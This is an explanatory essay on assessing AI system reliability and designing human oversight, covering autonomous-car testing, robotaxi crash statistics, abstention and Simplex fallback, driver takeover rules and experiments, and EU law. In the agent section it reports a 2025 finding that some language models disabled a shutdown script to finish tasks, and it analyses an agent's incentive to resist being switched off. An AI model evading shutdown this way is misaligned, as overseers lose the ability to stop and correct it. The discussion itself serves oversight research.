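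No real system behaves quite like that, but a faulty test can produce the same results. The test set may contain only easy cases, or the test oracle, which marks each output right or wrong, may miss failures. Testing then finds no failures, however badly the system would perform in use.

A failure can therefore be reassuring. One isolated failure in 500,000 trials rules out the all-or-nothing system and makes the assessor almost certain that she has the good one, whereas she would be 34% confident if there had been no failures. A failure is less reassuring in the full analysis, because milder forms of clustering remain possible, and Salako and Zhao find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed. They make an exception for a system that might be perfect, such as a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. A clean record never lowers confidence in such a system,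 because a perfect system is certain to produce one. They do not expect perfection from driving software that relies on machine learning.

These worst-case results give the lowest confidence that the evidence allows. An assessor can raise that confidence by ruling out the pessimistic explanations, for instance by checking that the test set includes hard cases and that the oracle catches planted errors. These checks may be a better use of her time than another half a million easy trials.

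### Changed conditions, updates and poor records

A system's failure rate depends on the conditions it operates in. Suppose a car's perception software fails once in a million miles in dry weather and once in a thousand in heavy rain. In a city where 1% of driving is in heavy rain, it fails once in about 91,000 miles. In a city where 10% is, the same software fails once in about 9,900 miles. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, accepts arguments that a component has proved itself in use. But *CUBICS* (2026) points out that the standard does not prescribe how to make these arguments for learned components, whose performance depends on the situation and changes over time.

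Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing the car with a *θ* of 90% needs in a second city after driving 69 million miles without a death in the first. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs none. If she is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, 170 million. The same figures apply to a software update that is probably no worse than the old version. Many developers update their software far more often than every 19 million miles, so strictly speaking much of their test record comes from older versions.

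Developers have sometimes pointed instead to a decline in disengagements, the occasions during road tests when a safety driver takes control of the car. Disengagements usually become rarer as the software improves, but Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating this as evidence of safety. As the software gets better, the driver is likely to trust it more and watch the road less, so some disengagements may disappear because she no longer notices when she should take over. Judging companies by the count also gives them a reason to reduce disengagements without reducing danger.

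The records may leave out too much. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor cannot tell whether it missed a hazard or braked needlessly. They show that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. An intervention also removes evidence of whether it was necessary. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their model.

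### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

The largest public record of an AI system driving without a person at the wheel comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five American metropolitan areas. Its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and compares the cars' crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
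|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which gives the range of crash rates compatible with a count. They treat the human rate as known, although it is uncertain too. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is outside the interval but still large.

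*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with injuries, so the advantage has held up while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold. Older cars without modern safety equipment, which are included in the human averages, explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

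The figures exclude motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo also pools many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes to compare. A recent release could therefore be worse than the average without the totals showing it.

Waymo's mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation assumed no deaths and no changes to the car or its driving conditions. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would fall just short of the 95% threshold. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths and does not report them separately.

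Waymo argues that cities should not wait for perfect cars. It cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument requires only a failure rate below the human rate, which is easy to test for common kinds of crash. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles according to Waymo, so by the 3/*p* rule, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that a car does better.

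The argument is strong for injuries on city streets but weaker for rare disasters, such as a fault that an update installs in every car at once, because an average over past miles is little evidence about them. The argument also implies a higher standard for a human backup, because on these figures a driver who took over at random moments would cause more injuries than she prevented. Waymo's record is not the software's alone, however, since its cars can already ask remote staff for information.

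## How fallback and override are designed and what the law requires

Any human backup, such as Waymo's remote staff, needs a trigger, steps that follow it, and conditions that must hold for those steps to work. Engineers decide these before a system goes into use, and their choices depend largely on how long the task can wait. A software agent, for example, can delete a folder before anyone notices.

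### Declining to answer

A diagnostic program can *abstain*, which means that it declines to answer and refers the case to a person. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, established when a system should do this in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a referral costs *c*. If the system's best answer is right with probability *q*, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − *q*. That is no more than the cost of a referral when 1 − *q* ≤ *c*, so the system should answer only if

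*q* ≥ 1 − *c*

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of possible answers and lets *c* vary from case to case, as it would if specialists were harder to reach at night. If one error is as bad as ten referrals, *c* is 0.1 and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. For 1,000 scans, the results might be as follows.

| Confidence | Scans | Cost of answering | Cost of referring | Cheaper choice |
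|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 80 | answer |
| 92% | 150 | 12 | 15 | answer |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 5 | refer |

Following the rule gives a total cost of 25, compared with 40 for answering everything and 100 for referring everything. But if the system reports 92% confidence on the middle group and is right on only 70% of those scans, it still answers all 150, gets 45 wrong instead of 12, and the total cost rises to 58. If it had reported 70%, the rule would have sent those scans to a radiologist, and the total cost would have been 28.

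*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which it never does in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the system only needs to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. With *c* at 0.2, for example, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Overconfidence therefore does harm when it moves a case to the wrong side of the threshold. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that many image classifiers were overconfident, and that dividing their internal scores by a single well-chosen number largely corrected this. The correction is reliable only for images like those the engineers used to choose the number.

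Errors can also be given different weights. With *c* at 0.1, a bleed detector that weights all errors equally refers every scan on which the probability of a bleed is between 10% and 90%. If a missed bleed has a weight of 10 and a false alarm still has a weight of 1, the detector should report "no bleed" only when the probability is below 1%, because 0.01 × 10 is 0.1. It then refers many more scans to the radiologist.

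One drawback of referring a case to a person is that the person may be wrong too, and that chance differs between cases. *Predict Responsibly* (2018), by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, introduced *learning to defer*, which trains a system on records of the person's decisions as well as on the correct answers. If consulting the person has no other drawback, the most accurate policy is to refer a case whenever the person is more likely than the machine to get it right. For example, a detector that is 60% sure about a small bleed next to bone should keep the case if radiologists get such scans right only 55% of the time. The method assumes that future radiologists will perform like those in the records, which may not hold when staff change or when a day's referrals are all hard cases.

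A system may also detect high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built in a way to pass the case to a person. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against assuming that a system will pass on uncertain cases. It suggests, for instance, that a welfare system should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with what they declared.

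### A simple controller behind a complex one

Abstention relies on the system's estimate of its own reliability, while the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), relies on a separate monitor. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine as long as a simpler, verified controller could still bring it to safety. The monitor checks the machine's state many times a second and switches to the simple controller if the next check might come too late. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a backup controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

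For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the switching point follows from school physics. Let *v* be its speed, *T* the time between checks, *a* the hardest acceleration the complex controller could command, and *b* the deceleration the simple controller can achieve by braking. The monitor has to switch if the remaining distance is less than

*vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle might cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the speed it might have reached by then. At 20 m/s, with ten checks a second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s², the limit is 43 metres. If a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s², the limit is 71 metres, and a monitor set for a dry road would switch about 27 metres too late.

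Overconfidence in the complex controller does no harm here, because the monitor does not use that controller's confidence. The guarantee depends on the braking figure, a sensor that detects the obstacle, and an adequate simple controller. Zhao and colleagues had this kind of subsystem in mind when they looked for evidence that could shorten road tests. Such a subsystem suits machines whose safe states engineers can define. No simple verified program can take over reading head scans, and nobody can define the safe states of a chatbot, for the same reason that nobody can write its specification.

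### Ten seconds to take the wheel

In a partly automated car, the driver is the backup controller but may be occupied with something else, such as watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. The car must issue a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over, when it approaches a known limit such as its motorway exit, meets something unplanned such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or detects a fault that affects its ability to comply with the regulation.

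1. The car issues the demand and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. It keeps driving.
2. Within 4 seconds it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver has not responded, it may begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre* no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It moves to the hard shoulder or another safer place if it is capable of changing lanes, and otherwise stops in its own lane.
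4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The driver has to restart the car before using it again.

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on measured takeover times, but the regulation does not leave everything to the driver. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it must therefore drive itself safely for 19 seconds and about half a kilometre after detecting that a person must take over. For a planned event such as an exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

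This design assumes that the car detects when it needs help and can still drive in the meantime. The regulation requires it to detect all such situations, but no test can show that it will. The fallback is least dependable for the most severe faults, because the car may then begin stopping immediately and may no longer meet the other requirements, and the regulation allows for this.

The car must also monitor whether the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and issues a demand within 15 seconds. Blinking shows that a driver is awake but not that she knows what is on the road. When she takes hold of the wheel in response to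 a demand, the system therefore switches off only if it also confirms that she is attentive, for example by checking that she is looking ahead.

Drivers can override the system by steering or by braking harder than it does. Steering has to exceed a threshold of force and duration, so that a knee against the wheel does not switch the system off. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk of a collision has passed.

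A driverless taxi has no driver to warn if its system fails. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving. The regulation is not yet in force, but according to a notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) records a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new rules.

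### Approval, stopping and undoing for software agents

A software agent uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or buying things. Its developers can make it pause before certain kinds of action, show the user what it proposes to do, and continue only if the user agrees. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, recommends this for actions with serious consequences. A California bill that Htin discusses in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* would require human approval before AI systems act in critical infrastructure.

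Approval protects nobody if users agree to everything without reading, so the number of prompts and the approval rates of real users both matter. By Chow's reasoning, the agent should ask when the chance that an action is wrong, multiplied by the harm the error would cause, exceeds the burden of asking. If the burden of asking counts as 1 and the harm of wrongly deleting a folder counts as 1,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.1%. If a backup makes the deletion easy to reverse and reduces the harm to 2, the agent should ask only when the chance exceeds 50%. This calculation favours asking too often because it assumes that a user who reads the prompt always recognises a wrong action.

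Some actions can't be exactly reversed. For a similar problem in databases, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's *Sagas* (1987) divided a long operation into steps and paired each step with a compensating one. A booking system that fails halfway through arranging a trip can then cancel the flight it has already reserved. An agent can do the same, but cancelling may involve a fee, and nothing can compensate for an email that the recipient has already read. Developers can delay such actions before they take effect, or reserve approval prompts for them.

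Stop controls can cause a similar problem. If an agent moving a database has deleted the old copy but not finished writing the new one, stopping it loses data. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, lists this among common design mistakes and recommends defining a safe state and testing the way the system reaches it. In a car, the minimum risk manoeuvre brings the vehicle to such a state.

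The stop control also has to work if the agent's goals give it a reason to keep running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses this problem. Suppose an agent estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking her is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting her decide is worth 6 if she always decides correctly, because she permits the action only when it helps. If she decides wrongly with probability *ε*, this value drops to 6 − 10*ε*, which is below 2 when *ε* exceeds 40%. An agent that maximises its user's benefit therefore has a reason to accept her override if it is uncertain what she wants and she is a fairly good judge.

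Nobody builds today's agents around an explicit estimate of this kind, so the result describes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how they will behave. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that, in some test runs, some language models disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a set of maths problems. The practical precaution is to put the stop control on a machine or account that the agent has no permission to change.

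### Working by hand during an outage

Some failures leave no system to override. When a hospital's records software goes down, staff declare an outage, switch to paper forms, consult a read-only copy of recent records if they have one, and type in the paper notes afterwards. These steps work only if the forms exist, staff have practised, and people can manage the workload by hand. Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 safety reports from such outages in *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018). In nearly half of them, staff had not followed the outage procedures or had none to follow.

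Practice matters because of deskilling, the loss of ability at a task that a machine usually does. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because continuous use of autopilots could weaken their skills. An organisation that does this gives up some of the machine's speed or accuracy on ordinary days to keep the skill.

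Even practised staff may be unable to keep up with the work when the software fails. Suppose software processes 100 benefit claims an hour and staff can manage 60 by hand. A five-hour outage leaves a backlog of 200. If the restored system can process only 10 extra claims an hour, clearing the backlog takes another 20 hours. An organisation that has cut its staff since it introduced the software has to decide in advance which work it will postpone.

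### When the machine overrides the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes caused 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up automatically, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and returns control to the pilot. It resembles a Simplex monitor, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller.

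By 2019 Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. This is the manufacturer's count, and it depends on judging that the pilots would not have recovered in time. There is little doubt about at least one case. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. He would probably have died under a rule that always gave the person final control.

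The break-even condition for human review applies here with the roles reversed. Suppose one flight hour in 100,000 would end in such a crash and the system prevents 90% of them. If a needless recovery did as much harm as a crash, the system would have to make fewer than one needless recovery per 100,000 hours to do more good than harm. A needless recovery usually causes only a moment's disruption, so more of them are acceptable. The designers were still cautious, because pilots who found the system a nuisance would have switched it off. Their priorities were, in order, to "do no harm", not to impede the pilot and to prevent collisions, so they accepted some crashes to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying.

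The case for sometimes giving an automatic system final authority is strong when the danger is easy to define, a person has too little time to act, and the right response is nearly always the same. The case also depends on the system having good data. Auto GCAS cannot avoid a tower that is missing from its map, and on the Boeing 737 MAX, automatic nose-down commands triggered by a faulty sensor contributed to two fatal crashes. Auto GCAS still lets a conscious pilot cancel a recovery.

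### What European law requires

European law mostly leaves the last word with people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. It requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that the people who oversee it can do the following, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page:

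- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

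These provisions concern an overseer's abilities and set no standard for results. She must be able to reverse a wrong output, but the Act does not specify a minimum catch rate or a maximum false override rate. It requires that she be able to remain aware of automation bias, but not that she resist it. The provisions cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they have no equivalent of fitting intentions.

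The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by EU safety law. The later date would probably apply to the bleed detector, because it is medical software. Article 14 does not apply to cars, because the Act leaves them to the rules on vehicle approval.

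Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

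A company could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities have advised that this does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan.

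Human review can also reduce errors more easily when it happens on request. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% wrong. Half of the 100 people it wrongs ask for a review, along with 2% of the other 9,900. Reviewers then see 248 cases, 50 of which are wrong. To correct more errors than they introduce, they have to be only about 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If they reviewed every decision, they would have to be 99 times as likely. But the other 50 errors remain, and people seldom contest a mistake in their own favour.

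### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Having a person involved could be worthwhile even if review made decisions slightly less accurate. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists correcting errors as only one of several roles for people in automated decisions. A person can also justify a decision to the people it affects, protect their dignity, or answer for the decision afterwards.

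Some arguments for having an official decide do not require her to predict better than the machine. The argument from accountability is that someone who loses her benefits should be able to find an official who made the decision, must explain it, and can be held responsible by a court or a superior. The argument from dignity is that a person should not have her life changed by a process in which nobody considered her as an individual. If a claimant tells an official about a bereavement and the official listens, that has value even if the result is the same. An official can also show mercy in cases the rules did not foresee.

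Reasons other than accuracy support human decisions only where the person has time, information and real discretion. Holding someone accountable is unjust if they could not have prevented the harm. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for operators who absorb the blame for design faults, and describes the position of social workers who use predictive software. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the score and a child dies, and for discrimination if they follow a score that proves discriminatory. An official who spends ten seconds on each file also does little to protect the dignity of the people affected. The reasons for human decisions are stronger for prison sentences and welfare payments than for sorting scans or pulling up a fighter jet.

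### The objection that people cannot do what the rules demand

Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell one from the other. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

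He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and could reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach in response to the AI Act.

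The EDPS reaches a similar diagnosis by listing twelve assumptions that it considers flawed, with an example of each.

| Assumption | Example the EDPS gives |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand over unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker, which missed signs of heart attacks |
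| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists who read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | A reoffending score that police in Durham, England, often followed |
| Operators have the authority to decide | England's 2020 exam grades, where outside advisers could not change the algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | The Boeing 737 MAX |
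| Operators have adequate means of overriding | A Polish system for sorting job seekers |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians misled by wrong advice with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable treatments |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police with little training in a domestic-violence risk score |
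| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, who was watching television |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australia's Robodebt scheme, where staff had targets for the number of debt notices |

The Polish example shows that staff can have the formal power to override a system but hardly be able to use it. Advisers had the authority to change the category that the software gave a job seeker. A better button for doing so would not have helped them, because they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of questions from their superiors.

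The examples show that each assumption can be false, but not how often, because the EDPS chose cases that went wrong and had no reason to include those where an official quietly corrected an error. Some examples also fit their assumption loosely. Babylon's checker gave bad advice, which is at least as much evidence of poor accuracy as of a failed handover. The list is most useful as a set of questions for an organisation to ask before it relies on human review.

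### Replies to the objection

The AI Act requires risk management, accuracy and robustness as well as human oversight, and the oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the other measures. This weakens the charge that the law uses people to excuse bad software, although a company under pressure may still treat them that way. The EDPS itself wants to keep oversight, and it wants organisations to give reviewers stable jobs, enough time, and protection from reprisals when they override a system. Its version of Sterz and colleagues' conditions replaces self-control with the authority to override, and it does not leave individual operators to meet them alone.

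Gaube and colleagues define oversight broadly, as layers of work by different people. One person corrects outputs in real time, developers review results over days or weeks to find drift or unfairness between groups, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. This answers part of Green's first objection, because an analyst with 10,000 loan decisions can see that a system refuses one group too often, which nobody can see from a single refusal. Later review does not help the person whose case went wrong before the analyst noticed. The amending regulation may strengthen this slower kind of oversight, as it requires the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems already in use.

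Htin accepts that the law requires a person to be present without ensuring that she can do the job, and would use negligence law to close this gap. Deployers would have a duty to design the work around human limits. For example, a court system might have judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, then reconcile any difference between the two. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume developers negligent unless they showed that they had followed a recognised safety standard. Both deployers and developers would have to report failures.

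Htin tests for negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, skipping a $50,000 redesign that would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss would be negligent, because the expected loss was $100,000. But companies rarely know this probability for a new system, which is the main reason for the reporting duty. Green's second objection applies to the protection for developers who follow a standard, since a company's paperwork could be perfect even if its reviewers catch no errors.

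Much of the remaining disagreement is about what should happen when no redesign would make oversight work. Htin's example is a diagnostic tool that a hospital buys because it finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see, even with training or extra time. Under Green's proposal, the hospital would have to admit before buying the tool that doctors could not check its results by eye, and then either justify using it without a human check or not use it. Article 14 would still require someone able to interpret the output correctly and override it. That person could do so by ordering a biopsy or a second kind of scan.

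## Experiments on taking over from a machine

Laws and design rules can give people the authority to take over from a machine, but their ability to do so depends on their attention, their knowledge of the situation and their skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation weakens all three. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where operators watched automatic controllers and stepped in when something went wrong.

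1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including abnormal conditions.
2. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.
3. Someone who has not been controlling a process does not know its current state well enough to make good decisions about it straight away.
4. Skills and knowledge fade when people do not use them.

Therefore the person takes over at the hardest moments, with less attention, information and skill than someone who had been in control all along.

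Premise 1 describes how engineers divide up the work. The other premises are claims about people that experiments can test. For premise 2, Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's studies from the 1940s, in which people watched a pointer move round a dial and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. She concluded that alarms would have to do the monitoring, which leaves open who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

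Her evidence for premise 3 was that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. A programmer who takes over a half-finished job from a software agent has the same gap in knowledge, though she can usually stop and read.

Premise 4 covers both manual control and knowledge of how the plant behaves. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. An operator who has only watched the plant for years may perform like a novice again, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own corrections.

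Bainbridge's conclusion is about the operator, not the whole system. A plant whose controller fails once in ten years may be safer than a manual one even if the operator handles the failure badly. Bainbridge did not measure any of these effects herself, and later experiments support some of her premises better than others.

### How far a car travels before the driver responds

Most of the experiments involve cars. Researchers let a car, usually a simulated one, drive itself for a while, then sound a warning or present a hazard and measure the *takeover time*, which is how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and found an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

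A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second, so in 2.72 seconds it travels

27.8 × 2.72 ≈ 76 metres

before the driver does anything. If she then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², she needs another 48 metres to stop, which makes 124 metres in all.

Takeover times varied a great deal with the circumstances. The table shows the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found between conditions within the same experiment, converted into the distance a car travels at 100 km/h.

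| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +37 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s | +33 m |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s | +14 m |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | +8 m |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s | −15 m |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | −16 m |
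| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | −28 m |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual warning* | −1.41 s | −39 m |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time to respond. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers with 3 seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. Takeover time is therefore partly a choice, since a driver with time to spare may check her mirrors or adjust her seat first. The longer warning still leaves her more room to stop. At 100 km/h, the average driver with a 3-second warning would have 52 metres left, barely more than the 48 metres needed to stop, and a slower driver would hit the obstacle. With 7 seconds, the average driver would have 110 metres left.

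UN Regulation 157 allows ten seconds, which is well above the overall mean, and an earlier review summarised by Zhang and colleagues considered ten seconds adequate. But crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one. Response times varied more where the average was longer, and the averages left out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their figures to set a safe warning time.

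A short takeover time can also be a bad sign. In some experiments, drivers under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. Takeover time ends when the driver touches the controls, even if she doesn't know what is in the next lane or why the car handed over. She can grip the wheel in a second or two, but to choose between braking and swerving she has to find the hazard, judge its speed and check for other traffic.

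### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

The clearest evidence that drivers can watch the road and still fail to take over comes from a test track in Sweden. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), written by researchers who all worked at Volvo Cars, reports three experiments with 106 drivers in total. The drivers supervised a car that seemed to steer and control its speed almost perfectly, and after 30 minutes they met an obstacle that the car would not avoid. In two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking straight at it.

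*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed video of those 76 drivers. Each had followed another car at up to 70 km/h until it swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. Drivers could have glimpsed the object over a crest about eight seconds earlier. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

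The experimenters had explained beforehand that the system had limits and that drivers might have to intervene, for example if an object was in the lane. They also reminded drivers who looked away to watch the road. Requiring 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. None of the drivers who crashed had braked, and about half had not begun to steer.

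Afterwards, 46 of the drivers reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, and 21 of them crashed. None of the 30 who reported low or moderate trust did. Both groups typically showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the high-trust drivers began to steer only 1.1 seconds before it, when the car was about 21 metres away, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. Many drivers had evidently noticed that something was wrong and waited for the car to deal with it.

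Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. Lower trust might also have drawbacks that this experiment could not measure, such as drivers braking for harmless shadows on ordinary trips. The experiment gives a catch rate of 72% (55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle) but no false override rate.

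Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that she is still driving. Their result weakens the second premise of the argument for keeping a person in reserve, that someone will notice a failure in time. Noticing a failure includes recognising that the machine will not fix the problem, and people have reason to assume that it will after the system has worked perfectly for half an hour.

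Supervising also delays responses to more ordinary hazards. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which people either drove manually or supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. Supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, than manual drivers, most of whom responded proactively as a hazard developed.

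### Seeing the facts and missing their meaning

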